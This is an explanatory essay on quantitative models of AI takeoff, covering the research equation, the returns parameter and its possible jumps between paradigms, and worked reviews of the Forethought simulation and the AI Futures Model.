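# Regime-dependent returns in quantitative models of AI takeoff

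## The returns parameter, and what it means for it to switch

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly matching human experts to far surpassing them. Estimates of its length range from months to decades, and much of the disagreement is about a feedback loop in which AI systems can do AI research, which produces better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in the 1960s. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

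Part of the loop already runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that they finished with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But the loop can still lose strength as it runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that Good was too quick to say an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because it may not come if ideas get harder to find or if some input that AI cannot supply becomes a bottleneck.

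In quantitative takeoff models, a growing workforce of AI researchers speeds up progress, while the growing difficulty of research slows it down. The outcome depends on the returns parameter, r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Most models hold r constant or let it decline gradually. But AI research has gone through several different approaches in the last fifteen years, and a new approach may have a different r. If r can jump up or down at unpredictable times, a forecast that assumes no jumps can be wrong even if its estimate of the current r is exactly right.

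### The research equation

The equation behind most of these models comes from the economics of growth, where Charles Jones introduced it in 1995. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the software level, meaning the quality of AI algorithms, data and methods, apart from the amount of hardware. dA/dt is how fast A rises, and E is research labour.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more research labour working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because people duplicate one another's work. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the stepping-on-toes effect.

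The exponent β (beta) measures how fast further improvements get harder to find as the software level A rises, an effect Ord calls fishing out. With β at 1, a research staff of constant size adds the same absolute amount to A every month, so the percentage gain shrinks over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up, such as removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data.

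While people do the research, E grows about as fast as companies can hire. Full automation, the point at which AI systems do all AI research, ties E to A instead:

E = kA, where k is a constant.

Chan and colleagues give two justifications for assuming that E doubles when A doubles. If better software only lets AI systems run on less compute, doubling efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many automated researchers. If better software instead makes the systems more capable, E still doubles with A provided that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, an assumption Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. Tadepalli rejects the idea that more researchers can substitute for better ones, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than a leading researcher in the field. Ord accepts the equation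 as a description of a "labour explosion", which gives a lower bound on what a process that also raised intelligence could do.

Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ.

Dividing by the software level, A, gives its growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

Doubling times follow from the same formula. The time A takes to double is proportional to A^(β−λ), where A is the starting level. The next doubling starts from a level twice as high, so **each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last**. This ratio is the same at every level, so the doubling times form a geometric series, which makes the model easy to work by hand.

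### Returns below, at and above 1

The returns parameter, r = λ/β, is the number of times the software level A doubles when cumulative research input, meaning all research labour to date, doubles once. This reading follows from Tadepalli's integration of the equation, in which A^β grows in proportion to cumulative research, discounted for duplicated work. If the research staff grows exponentially, then by the time total labour to date has doubled, the staff has doubled too. The discounted total has grown by a factor of 2^λ, and in the long run so has A^β. A itself has therefore grown by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is r doublings.

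After full automation, those r doublings of the software level are also r doublings of the workforce. When r is above 1, a doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the staff available for the next one, which therefore takes less time. If nothing else intervenes, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which better software accelerates AI progress with no growth in hardware. When r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time, so the software level, A, grows exponentially. When r is below 1, the staff less than doubles and each doubling of cumulative research takes longer than the last. The growth rate of A then falls, but A keeps rising. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1, for example, it ends up growing as the fifth power of time.

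Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on β, because λ − β equals β(r − 1). In a research field with an r of 1.4, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last if β is 1, and 87% as long if β is 0.5.

The papers also use the letter r for different quantities, which can confuse anyone reading several of them together. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, 1+λ−β. His r and the ratio λ/β both have their threshold at 1 and are almost equal when β is close to 1, so the difference is easy to miss. But when λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. Forethought, a research group that built a widely cited takeoff simulation, writes r_cog for the returns to cognitive labour.

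### Nine doublings in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the equation to ask how soon progress would reach ten times its present pace after full automation. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research, so r is about 1.39. They set the first doubling time at 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements alone currently take to double training efficiency.

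The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of the software level multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and takes about 76% as long as the one before. A tenfold growth rate requires about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round up to nine and sum the doubling times, 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76), to get about 17 months. By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

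The table sets this case beside two others with the same first doubling of 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for nine doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 75 months | no limit |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40.5 months | no limit |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 17 months | 19 months |

In the last column, r is above 1, so the doubling times have a finite sum, here 4.5 / (1 − 0.763), or 19 months. The tenth doubling takes 12 days, and the infinitely many doublings after the ninth fit into about seven weeks. The model's software level therefore becomes infinite at month 19, called the explosion time, though nobody in the field seems to expect this to happen. Ord treats such a date the way physicists treat a singularity in an equation, as a sign that some neglected process must take over beforehand.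 Chan and colleagues name two candidates: some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers there are, and hardware speed is limited. They add that economists have checked equations of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in question here.

Two of the inputs are somewhat doubtful. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months as the length of the whole first doubling, but that figure describes the present pace, and the pace rises during the doubling. Starting from the present pace instead brings both dates forward by a little over two months. The λ of 1.40 is stranger. It means that doubling the staff multiplies the pace by 2.6, whereas Ord and Tadepalli both restrict λ to 1 or less because parallel researchers get in each other's way. Tadepalli observes that data cannot pin down λ separately from the other exponents but can be used to estimate the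 ratio. The r in this calculation is therefore better supported than the λ and β used to calculate the months.

The larger condition is that r stays constant. Chan and colleagues explicitly condition their result on this, and they say in a note that r must eventually drop below 1 because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits, though how far away those limits are is unknown.

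### Paradigms and regimes

A paradigm is a shared approach to building AI within which researchers make successive improvements. How many paradigms AI has had depends on how broadly one uses the word. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) uses it very broadly. In that paper, the current paradigm consists of scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and developing algorithms that use both more efficiently. Leaving it would mean switching to something like systems that hardly learn at all, or emulations of human minds. Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect no such switch in the foreseeable future, because money, hardware and expertise are concentrated on the current approach and they know of no alternative that is close to competitive.

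*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) counts three breakthroughs in 14 years: the image-recognition network AlexNet (2012), the Transformer design that today's language models use (2017), and large language models themselves. All three fall within DeepMind's single paradigm. Chan and colleagues use a narrower definition, citing as a novel paradigm the training of language models to reason through problems, which dates from 2024. A switch within a few years looks unlikely under DeepMind's broad definition, but under the narrow one it would be surprising to go long without a switch. The definition therefore largely determines any estimate of how often paradigms arrive, and a forecast is incomplete without it.

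Whether an advance is called a new paradigm matters less for takeoff speed than how it affects returns. A regime is a stretch of progress during which λ and β, which govern returns, keep the same values or decline by a single rule. A new paradigm starts a new regime only if it changes λ, β or the rule by which they decline, and some paradigms may change none of these.

### Constant, declining and switching returns

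Under constant returns, λ and β stay fixed for as long as the model runs, as in the 17-month calculation. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists often write the Jones equation this way, but do not do so themselves. They warn that acceleration at one time does not imply that it will continue forever.

In a smooth decline, r falls as the software level rises. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could happen: as AI labour becomes abundant, human judgement, computing power for experiments or good data becomes the scarce input, and further gains in AI ability add less to research. In the Forethought simulation, returns fall as software nears a ceiling. Smooth decline can also remove the explosion time even if r never falls below 1. One of Ord's examples is dA/dt = A × log(A). In the terms used here, its r starts above 1 and falls towards 1 without ever reaching it. A grows faster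 than any exponential but is finite at every date.

In a switching model, r jumps to a new value when a new regime begins, at a random time. Random arrivals are common in economics. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's theory of creative destruction, for example, innovations arrive by chance, at a rate that depends on research spending. Each innovation in their model raises the level of technology, whereas an arrival in a switching model changes the returns to further research. A value of r measured in one regime may therefore not hold in the next, and r could rise above 1 again after falling below it. The physical limits that Chan and colleagues invoke mean that r must eventually fall below 1 and stay there, but it could cross 1 several times before that.

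The modeller must also decide what drives the arrival rate, which is the chance that a new paradigm appears per unit of time, research effort or progress. The choice matters most during an explosion. If the chance is fixed per year, a new paradigm is unlikely to appear during an explosion that lasts 17 months. If it is fixed per unit of research effort, a workforce that has doubled nine times finds new paradigms about 500 times as fast as it did before the doublings.

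### What a new paradigm can change

A breakthrough can raise the software level, change the returns to further research, or raise the highest reachable level. These changes have quite different consequences, though people tend to describe all of them as AI "taking off".

The first kind of change is a jump in the level of A. If a single discovery quadrupled A on the day of full automation in the case that Chan and colleagues work out, it would skip the first two doublings and save about eight months, moving the explosion time from month 19 to month 11. Each doubling would still take 76% as long as the last. Shah and colleagues describe something close to this when they say that a radically different training technique could bring a discontinuous improvement while staying within the paradigm. Their example of techniques that scale differently is the Transformer and the LSTM, an older network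 for processing text. But Chan and colleagues note that the Transformer's gains are large at high training compute and fairly small at low compute, so the size of the jump depends on when one measures it.

A change in r can leave the current level of A unchanged but alter its later growth. If λ falls to 0.8 and β to 1, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, whereas before the change each took 24% less time. Shah and colleagues also allow for such a change, writing that a large enough paradigm shift could create a new set of subproblems and "a qualitatively different rate of progress". Unless the modeller resets the constant c to compensate, the new exponents also change the growth rate at the moment of the switch, so the model mixes a change in returns with a sudden change in speed. For example, if A is measured in multiples of its starting level and c stays the same, making this change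 of exponents after nine doublings would immediately cut the growth rate about fortyfold.

Raising the ceiling on progress has a different effect, which depends on how close progress already is to the ceiling. Ord's textbook case is logistic growth, in which progress starts out exponential and flattens as it nears a maximum. If A is at a tenth of the ceiling, making the ceiling ten times higher moves the exponent on A only from 0.89 to 0.99, so the main effect is to prolong the existing near-exponential growth. If A is at half the ceiling, the same change moves the exponent from 0 to 0.95, which restores near-exponential growth.

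Lu and colleagues offer some evidence that ceilings and returns can move in opposite directions. They tracked the number of ideas in use in computer science from 1990 to 2025, counting each stable noun in the abstracts of 7.2 million papers as an idea. AlexNet and the Transformer each raised the number of ideas the field could sustain, but a decline followed each time, modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. The count for large language models has begun to bend down before reaching its new maximum, although they consider that record too short for a firm conclusion. Nouns in abstracts are a very indirect measure of the software level, and a field can use fewer words while its systems improve quickly. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that a paradigm with a higher ceiling will also have better returns.

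## The Forethought simulation: returns that decline smoothly to a ceiling

In the Forethought simulation, r starts at an uncertain value and then falls steadily as software improves. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use the simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* to estimate how much AI progress better software alone could bring after full automation. They put the chance of three or more years of progress within one year at 57%, and the chance of ten or more at 18%. Both figures depend heavily on the rule for how r falls, which has little direct evidence behind it.

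### The scenario and the update rule

The simulation starts when an AI company reaches full automation. Davidson and Houlden assume that its AI systems are then equivalent to 30 copies of every human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. The choice is somewhat arbitrary. Weaker systems would start a slower explosion, and hardware growth, which the simulation leaves out, would then matter more. Much stronger systems could exist only after a good part of the explosion had already happened.

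From then on the company's hardware stays constant, and nobody pauses to study the new systems, make them safe or assess legal risks. The software level, A, doubles when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI systems would. This definition makes research labour proportional to A, though someone still has to guess how many copies a given gain in capability is worth.

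Davidson and Houlden take the research equation from the previous section and add hardware for experiments as a second input:

research input = labour^α × hardware^(1−α)

The simulation's median value for α is 0.5, so a tenfold increase in labour always multiplies research input by about three, however scarce hardware becomes relative to labour. Anyone who expects experiments to become a hard bottleneck will therefore think the simulated progress is too fast. With hardware constant, the pace of progress depends on labour through the exponent p = λα, and the returns parameter becomes r = p/β, with the same meaning as before.

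The whole simulation then consists of four updates, which run once for every doubling of software:

- new A = 2 × A
- new time = time + T
- new T = T × 2^(p(1/r − 1))
- new r = r − r₀/N

T is the current doubling time, r₀ is the starting value of r, and N is the number of doublings between the start and the ceiling. The update for T follows from the research equation, because p(1/r − 1) equals β − p. The update for r is an added assumption. It subtracts the same amount, r₀/N, after each doubling, so r reaches 0 at the ceiling, where no amount of research would improve software further. Since p stays fixed during a run, β rises as r falls, so improvements get harder to find at an increasing rate.

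Under this rule, r falls to 1 after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings to the ceiling, where r₀ is its starting value. Progress therefore accelerates for the first 17% of the doublings in a run that starts at r = 1.2 and for the first 72% in a run that starts at 3.6.

### The four inputs

Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times and draw four inputs at random for each run.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
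|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Starting r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Parallel-labour exponent, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The simulation samples the distance to the ceiling uniformly from its range. It samples the other inputs log-uniformly, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

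The initial speed-up comes partly from interviews. Five AI researchers guessed how much systems of this strength would speed up AI progress overall, and their answers averaged fivefold. If software accounts for half of progress, that means a tenfold speed-up of software. When the same researchers estimated separate sources of gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the implied figure rose to 28. The model's equation gives 15. In that calculation, having thirty times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8 times, and thirty times the thinking speed multiplies that by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

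The exponent p has the least support. Its median is the product of an α of 0.5 and a λ of 0.6, and Forethought knows of no good evidence about λ.

### A run at the median values

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled about every three months. An eightfold speed-up cuts that to 0.375 months, or about 11 days. To place the ceiling, they count a year of progress as four doublings, so a ceiling 11 years of progress away is 44 doublings away. Over those 44 doublings, r falls by 1.2, or about 0.027 per doubling.

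For the first update of T, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), which is −0.05. Two to that power is 0.966, so the second doubling takes 3.4% less time than the first. The table below repeats this calculation for later doublings. Its last column gives progress in the unit used in the published results, years of recent AI progress from hardware and software together. Software supplies half of that progress, so one such year equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings.

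| Doubling | r at its start | Length in days | Months since start | Years of AI progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 11.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 11.0 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 9.8 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 11.6 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 0.57 | 24.5 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 26 | 0.52 | 34.0 | 12.0 | 3.25 |

Software progress accelerates very little in this run. At its fastest, around the ninth doubling, it is only 16% faster than at the start, and by the sixteenth it is slower than it began. Nearly all the speed comes from the initial jump in research labour. The first year brings 26 doublings, compared with 32 if the pace had stayed at eight times today's, and the second year adds only five more.

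The decline in r makes a large difference. If r stayed at 1.2 and everything else were the same, the explosion time would fall in month 11.

However, the conversion of four doublings to a year conflicts with the published results. At that rate, even the most distant ceiling, 16 years away, is only 64 doublings from the start. The results use eight doublings to a year, so 64 doublings would allow at most eight years of progress, yet 18% of the published runs deliver ten or more. The simulation evidently places the ceiling further away than the stated conversion implies. If eight doublings count as a year throughout, the median ceiling is 88 doublings away, r falls below 1 after the fifteenth doubling, and the first year brings about 35 doublings, or 4.4 years of progress. With either conversion, the median run passes three years of progress and does not accelerate much.

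### Results

Davidson and Houlden also ran two variants. In one, the company has to retrain its AI systems from scratch for each generation and spends some of its software gains on shortening the training runs. In the other, AI systems speed up research gradually over five years before full automation.

| Version | 3+ years of progress in one year | 10+ years in one year | 3+ years in four months | 10+ years in four months |
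|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| Gradual automation | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

For scale, three years passed between the language model GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and another three between ChatGPT and o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. Davidson and Houlden consider these percentages accurate to one significant figure at most.

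The chance that r starts above 1 is 58%, almost the same as the chance of three years of progress in one year, but some runs meet only one of these conditions. A run with r at 1.2 that starts only twice as fast as today needs more than three years to complete 24 doublings. A run with r at 0.9 that starts 32 times as fast as today completes them in under eight months, even though it slows down from the start. Eth and Davidson (2025) made a similar point with an r of 0.7 in an earlier Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* If the first doubling takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, which they compare to the recent pace of AI progress from all sources.

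Ten years of progress in one year is harder to achieve, because it requires both a ceiling more than ten years away and an r that stays above 1 for much of the way there. The gradual variant changes these two inputs the most. It starts earlier, when software is less advanced, so Davidson and Houlden raise the median r to 1.7 and move the ceiling three years further away. They attribute the increase from 18% to 32% to these higher inputs.

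### From a measured 1.4 to a median of 1.2

Davidson and Houlden reach their median r of 1.2 by making five large adjustments to the 1.4 that the research group Epoch AI measured for image recognition (a later section examines the data). The two figures are close only because the adjustments happen to nearly cancel.

| Adjustment | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | Measured: training efficiency in image recognition |
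| Better training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 | A figure chosen between two rough estimates |
| Improvements made after training | 4 | Judgement |
| Hardware for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| No larger hardware to find new algorithms for | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured doubling times |
| Returns worsen before full automation | 1.2 | Assumes a steady decline to the ceiling |

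The first adjustment is there because a company can use a gain in training efficiency to train a better model, which may be worth more than extra copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of software, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden choose 2. The next adjustment, a factor of 1.45, covers techniques such as fine-tuning and better prompting. The cut from 4 to 3 reflects the loss of the hardware growth that helps researchers run more experiments today. Davidson and Houlden give no calculation for either of these last two adjustments.

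Davidson and Houlden cut r to 1.7 by multiplying it by 9/16, the ratio of two estimates of how quickly training efficiency in image recognition doubles. Epoch found a doubling time of 9 months, while the AI company OpenAI found 16 months by tracking the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance. The adjustment treats the whole gap as the effect of growing hardware, but some of it may reflect different years, since Epoch's data run to 2022 and OpenAI's stop in 2019.

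The final step applies the simulation's rule for the decline of r to the years before the simulation starts. If software is about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from its ceiling and r falls steadily to 0, then r falls by 0.17 per order of magnitude. Forethought expects three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which lowers r by about 0.5. The assumption of steady decline therefore lowers the starting r and then lowers it further during each run.

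Small changes to this chain matter a great deal because 1.2 is close to the threshold. Using 1.7 instead of 2 for the value of better capabilities lowers the final r to 1.0, and using 2.5 raises it to 1.5. Leaving out the improvements made after training gives 0.8. Davidson and Houlden also run a separate check that counts only gains in the efficiency of running AI systems, which avoids putting a value on capability. This check gives an r of roughly 1 to 2. They sample r from a ninefold range, which seems about right given how many of the steps are guesses.

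### How fast should returns decline?

Eth and Davidson had argued that r must reach 0 at the physical limits of software, but said it was unclear how quickly. A straight-line decline is a simple assumption, and Davidson and Houlden write in an appendix that it could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the ceiling if many of the remaining improvements require huge experiments that the company lacks the hardware to run. Or they might stay near their present value until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

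The choice between these possibilities can matter as much as the value of r. At the median inputs, if r stayed at 1.2 throughout, software would complete all 44 doublings in less than nine months. With the straight-line decline, it would complete 26 in a year and then slow so much that the last doubling before the ceiling would take about 600,000 years.

In online discussion of the paper, Davidson suggested that the rule keeps r above 1 for too long in runs where r starts high. If r started at 4 and the ceiling were 15 orders of magnitude away, the rule would keep r above 1 for more than 11 of them, whereas he thought r had a good chance of dropping below 1 after only a few. This worry seems reasonable, but it applies mainly to runs that produce ten years of progress and much less to those that reach three.

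### The ceiling, and whether the apparatus outruns the evidence

The distance to the ceiling is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden start by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's learning up to about age 30 takes an estimated 10^24 computing operations, while Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researchers will take 10^28. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a gain of four orders of magnitude, which they widen to a range of two to six.

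They then list ways to improve on the brain. People learn from little data relative to the number of connections in their brains, and correcting that might give a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might give a factor of 3 to 300, escaping the brain's physical constraints 3 to 100, and fundamentally better learning algorithms 3 to 30. With a few smaller items, the product comes to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. They lower the upper end to 10 orders of magnitude because 14 seems extreme to them and some of the items may overlap. The two stages together give 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year.

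One reader objected in the discussion that the model is much more detailed than the knowledge behind it. The reader asked why better learning algorithms should give a 3- to 30-fold gain and not 300-fold or three-million-fold. Known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. Much of the evidence for the initial speed-up also came from five people's guesses. The reader worried that a forty-page paper with a Monte Carlo simulation (one that draws its inputs at random many times) would lead people to overestimate how much evidence supports the forecast.

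Davidson replied that the model is only four lines long, and that the paper is long because it tries to estimate the inputs as well as possible. He argued that without the simulation, his reasoning would be harder to check and nobody could try other inputs. He accepted much of the complaint about the ceiling, which he had estimated by asking various people to guess the possible gains, and agreed that the range should be wider. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's claim about how big an explosion would be, and added warnings about guesswork.

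He then raised the top of the ceiling range by six orders of magnitude and reran the simulation. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years in four months rose from about zero to about 10%. So the criticism considerably weakens the estimates for the most extreme outcomes but has little effect on the three-year estimate, which depends mostly on r and the initial speed-up.

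### New paradigms in a smooth model

The ceiling also explains the paper's conclusion that AI progress will not average 30 times its recent pace over a year without a major paradigm shift. No run has a ceiling more than 16 years of progress away at the recent pace, so no run can produce 30 years of progress. Davidson and Houlden make the same point, writing that 30 years of progress would take either 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or a new paradigm that brings massive progress in some other way. They think the new paradigm is more likely.

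They also acknowledge that smooth trends leave out the possibilities that superhuman AI systems discover a radically new paradigm and that the present paradigm stops yielding progress soon after full automation. They therefore expect the simulation to understate the chances of both very large and very small explosions.

Drawing r from a wide range does not make up for this. Each run draws r once, at the start, so the spread between runs represents uncertainty about the starting value. Within each run, r then falls in a straight line to 0, so an explosion that has begun to fade never picks up again.

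A paradigm shift may even be more likely in this scenario than it is today. Eth and Davidson suggest that, with hardware fixed and the number of automated researchers growing, the field might move away from machine learning towards methods that need fewer experiments, perhaps even to designing AI systems explicitly instead of training them. They argue that methods that use a lot of computation have outperformed others in the past, arguably because hardware grew so much faster than the number of researchers. Under full automation with constant hardware, the number of researchers would grow faster than hardware.

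A switching version of the simulation would mainly change the update for r. Instead of always subtracting a fixed amount, the simulation would have some chance at each step of drawing a new r₀, along with a new N if the new paradigm has a different ceiling. The update for T could stay the same. It sets each doubling time relative to the previous one, so a new r would change how progress accelerates from then on without a sudden jump in its pace. A breakthrough that also immediately improved existing systems would require changing the update for A.

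The result would also depend on what drives the arrival rate of new paradigms. In the median run, doublings take about 10 days at their shortest and 34 days by the end of the year. If each doubling had a fixed chance of producing a new paradigm, new paradigms would arrive more than three times as often when progress is fastest as at the end of the year, when one would be most needed to restart progress.

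## The AI Futures Model: a forecast with fixed research difficulty

The AI Futures Model keeps β fixed throughout each run, whereas β rises during each run of the Forethought simulation. Its feedback loop depends mainly on how well AI systems choose experiments. Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Alex Kastner and Daniel Kokotajlo published the model in December 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*. Under Lifland's settings, 38% of runs meet the condition for an explosion driven by better choice of experiments alone. The equations do not include new paradigms, though Kokotajlo wondered in the same post whether they should.

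### From coding to research taste

The model measures AI ability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the software level, A. As effective compute grows, AI systems take over more coding tasks. The first stage ends with the automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The December version estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete.

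Coding alone cannot sustain an explosion, because experiments also need computing power. The model combines coding labour and experiment compute in a formula where each can only partly replace the other. Even unlimited coding labour would therefore speed up research by only a limited factor. The modellers are very unsure of this factor; their 90% interval is 2 to 201.

The second stage automates research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so it can raise output without extra hardware. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and under Lifland's original settings a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. AI taste grows as a power of effective compute. When it matches the best human researcher's, AI systems can do all AI research, and the third stage, the feedback loop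 itself, begins.

Beyond that point, the model extrapolates far outside human experience. One reader noted that, in the model, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median has ideas about 50 times better, and did not know whether that was right. The modellers' survey of 12 people suggests that taste rises by about the same factor per standard deviation within the human range, but it provides little evidence about what happens above that range.

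### When taste outruns difficulty

The research equation here replaces E^λ with research effort, which is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. If hardware is fixed and coding brings no further gains, research effort is proportional to A^m, so the growth rate of the software level is proportional to A^(m−β). Progress accelerates if m is larger than β, which in the terms used so far means that r = m/β is above 1. The modellers call this a taste-only singularity.

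At Lifland's December medians, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so r is 0.79. Each doubling of research speed then takes 2^(β/m − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the last. Each doubling of software takes only 5% longer than the last, but research speed doubles only once for every four doublings of software, so the two figures are consistent.

The group's earlier forecast, for the scenario *AI 2027*, assumed much sharper acceleration. It used an r of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another, so each doubling of research speed took roughly 0.7 times as long as the last. Only 17% of runs in the new model accelerate that sharply. The modellers attribute most of the difference to slower growth in taste, the parameter that determines whether the loop explodes. Direct measurements of AI taste barely existed, so they estimated its growth from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on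 other skills.

### What stays fixed and what varies

Each run uses fixed values for β, the taste exponent, and the degree to which parallel work and scarce compute slow research. Compute and human staff change over time along paths the modellers supply. Taste has an upper limit, so its growth eventually slows, but the modellers say this usually has little effect before superintelligence.

The model draws its uncertain parameters for each run, and some of the draws are correlated. In runs where coding ability improves quickly, for instance, taste tends to improve quickly too. As a result, 35% of the runs that reach superhuman coding in 2027 are more aggressive than the *AI 2027* forecast, about twice the share among all runs. A forecaster who expects the next paradigm to change β can only widen the range from which each run draws β, as with r in the Forethought simulation.

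A run can reach superintelligence without a taste-only singularity because hardware grows in this model, unlike in Forethought's. Superintelligence here means an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

| From automated coder to superintelligence | Model output, Lifland's settings | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
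| Within one year | 26% | 30% |
| Within three years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | 5 years | 2 years |

Kokotajlo's overall median was a year and a half. Lifland makes a large adjustment for two main reasons. First, AI would speed up hardware research, chip production and the wider economy, none of which the model includes. Second, AI companies with vast amounts of research labour could move to kinds of research that need less computing power, much as Eth and Davidson had suggested. This second reason is the closest that Lifland's adjustments come to a new paradigm. It leads him to expect a somewhat faster takeoff overall, but he gives no date for such a shift and no new value of β.

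### Kokotajlo's question about new paradigms

Kokotajlo thought present methods might lack two important abilities, continuing to learn after training and learning from little data. But he found it plausible that scaled-up versions of current systems could automate nearly all AI research anyway, and he expected paradigm shifts of this sort to follow soon after research accelerated. This implies that the rate of paradigm shifts depends on research effort rather than calendar time.

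He also asked whether forecasters should model new paradigms as "a % chance per year of changing the slope" of the task-length trend. This has the basic form of a switching model, although it concerns the trend before full automation and does not change β. In a note on the same trend, he considered a sudden jump as an alternative to a smooth curve. He pointed out that if the date of the jump is uncertain, the probability that it has happened rises fairly smoothly over time. This may be why smooth models seem adequate. But an average over many possible histories can be smooth even when every one of them contains a jump, and a company or government will experience only one of those histories.

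One reader asked why past rates of diminishing returns should still apply once AI systems assist with the research. Another argued that taste consists of learned hunches about which experiments will succeed, so it becomes less useful as the field moves into unfamiliar areas. If so, a new paradigm might lower taste at first even while making further improvements easier to find. A switching version of this model would then need to change the level of taste as well as β.

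### The 2026 revisions

Two updates have since revised the forecasts, and neither adds new paradigms. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median date for the automated coder to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, with only minor changes to takeoff. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made larger changes to takeoff. The model now simulates the training run needed to put software improvements to use, a step the original 33-parameter model left out. This slows takeoff and makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

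Lifland's new taste settings have the opposite effect. After seeing early results from an unpublished evaluation of AI research taste, he raised the rate at which AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 and the advantage of a top researcher from 3.7 to 4. Under the model's formula for taste, these changes raise m by about 16%. With β and everything else unchanged, r would rise from 0.79 to about 0.91, which would close more than half the gap to the threshold.

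Halstead randomly capped the time from automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal chances. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. The AI Futures Project says the caps allow for automated hardware research and the minimum allows for unknown steps that must happen in sequence. Both change the length of a takeoff after the simulation has produced it, so they cannot make progress stall and restart.

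The evaluation group METR built a much simpler related model with eight parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out research taste and full automation, so it forecasts timelines but not takeoff. It also holds β constant within a run, but draws the value from a range of 0.3 to 1, almost all of it above Lifland's December median. The two models define research effort differently, so their β values are not strictly comparable, but the gap shows that there is little agreement on the parameter.

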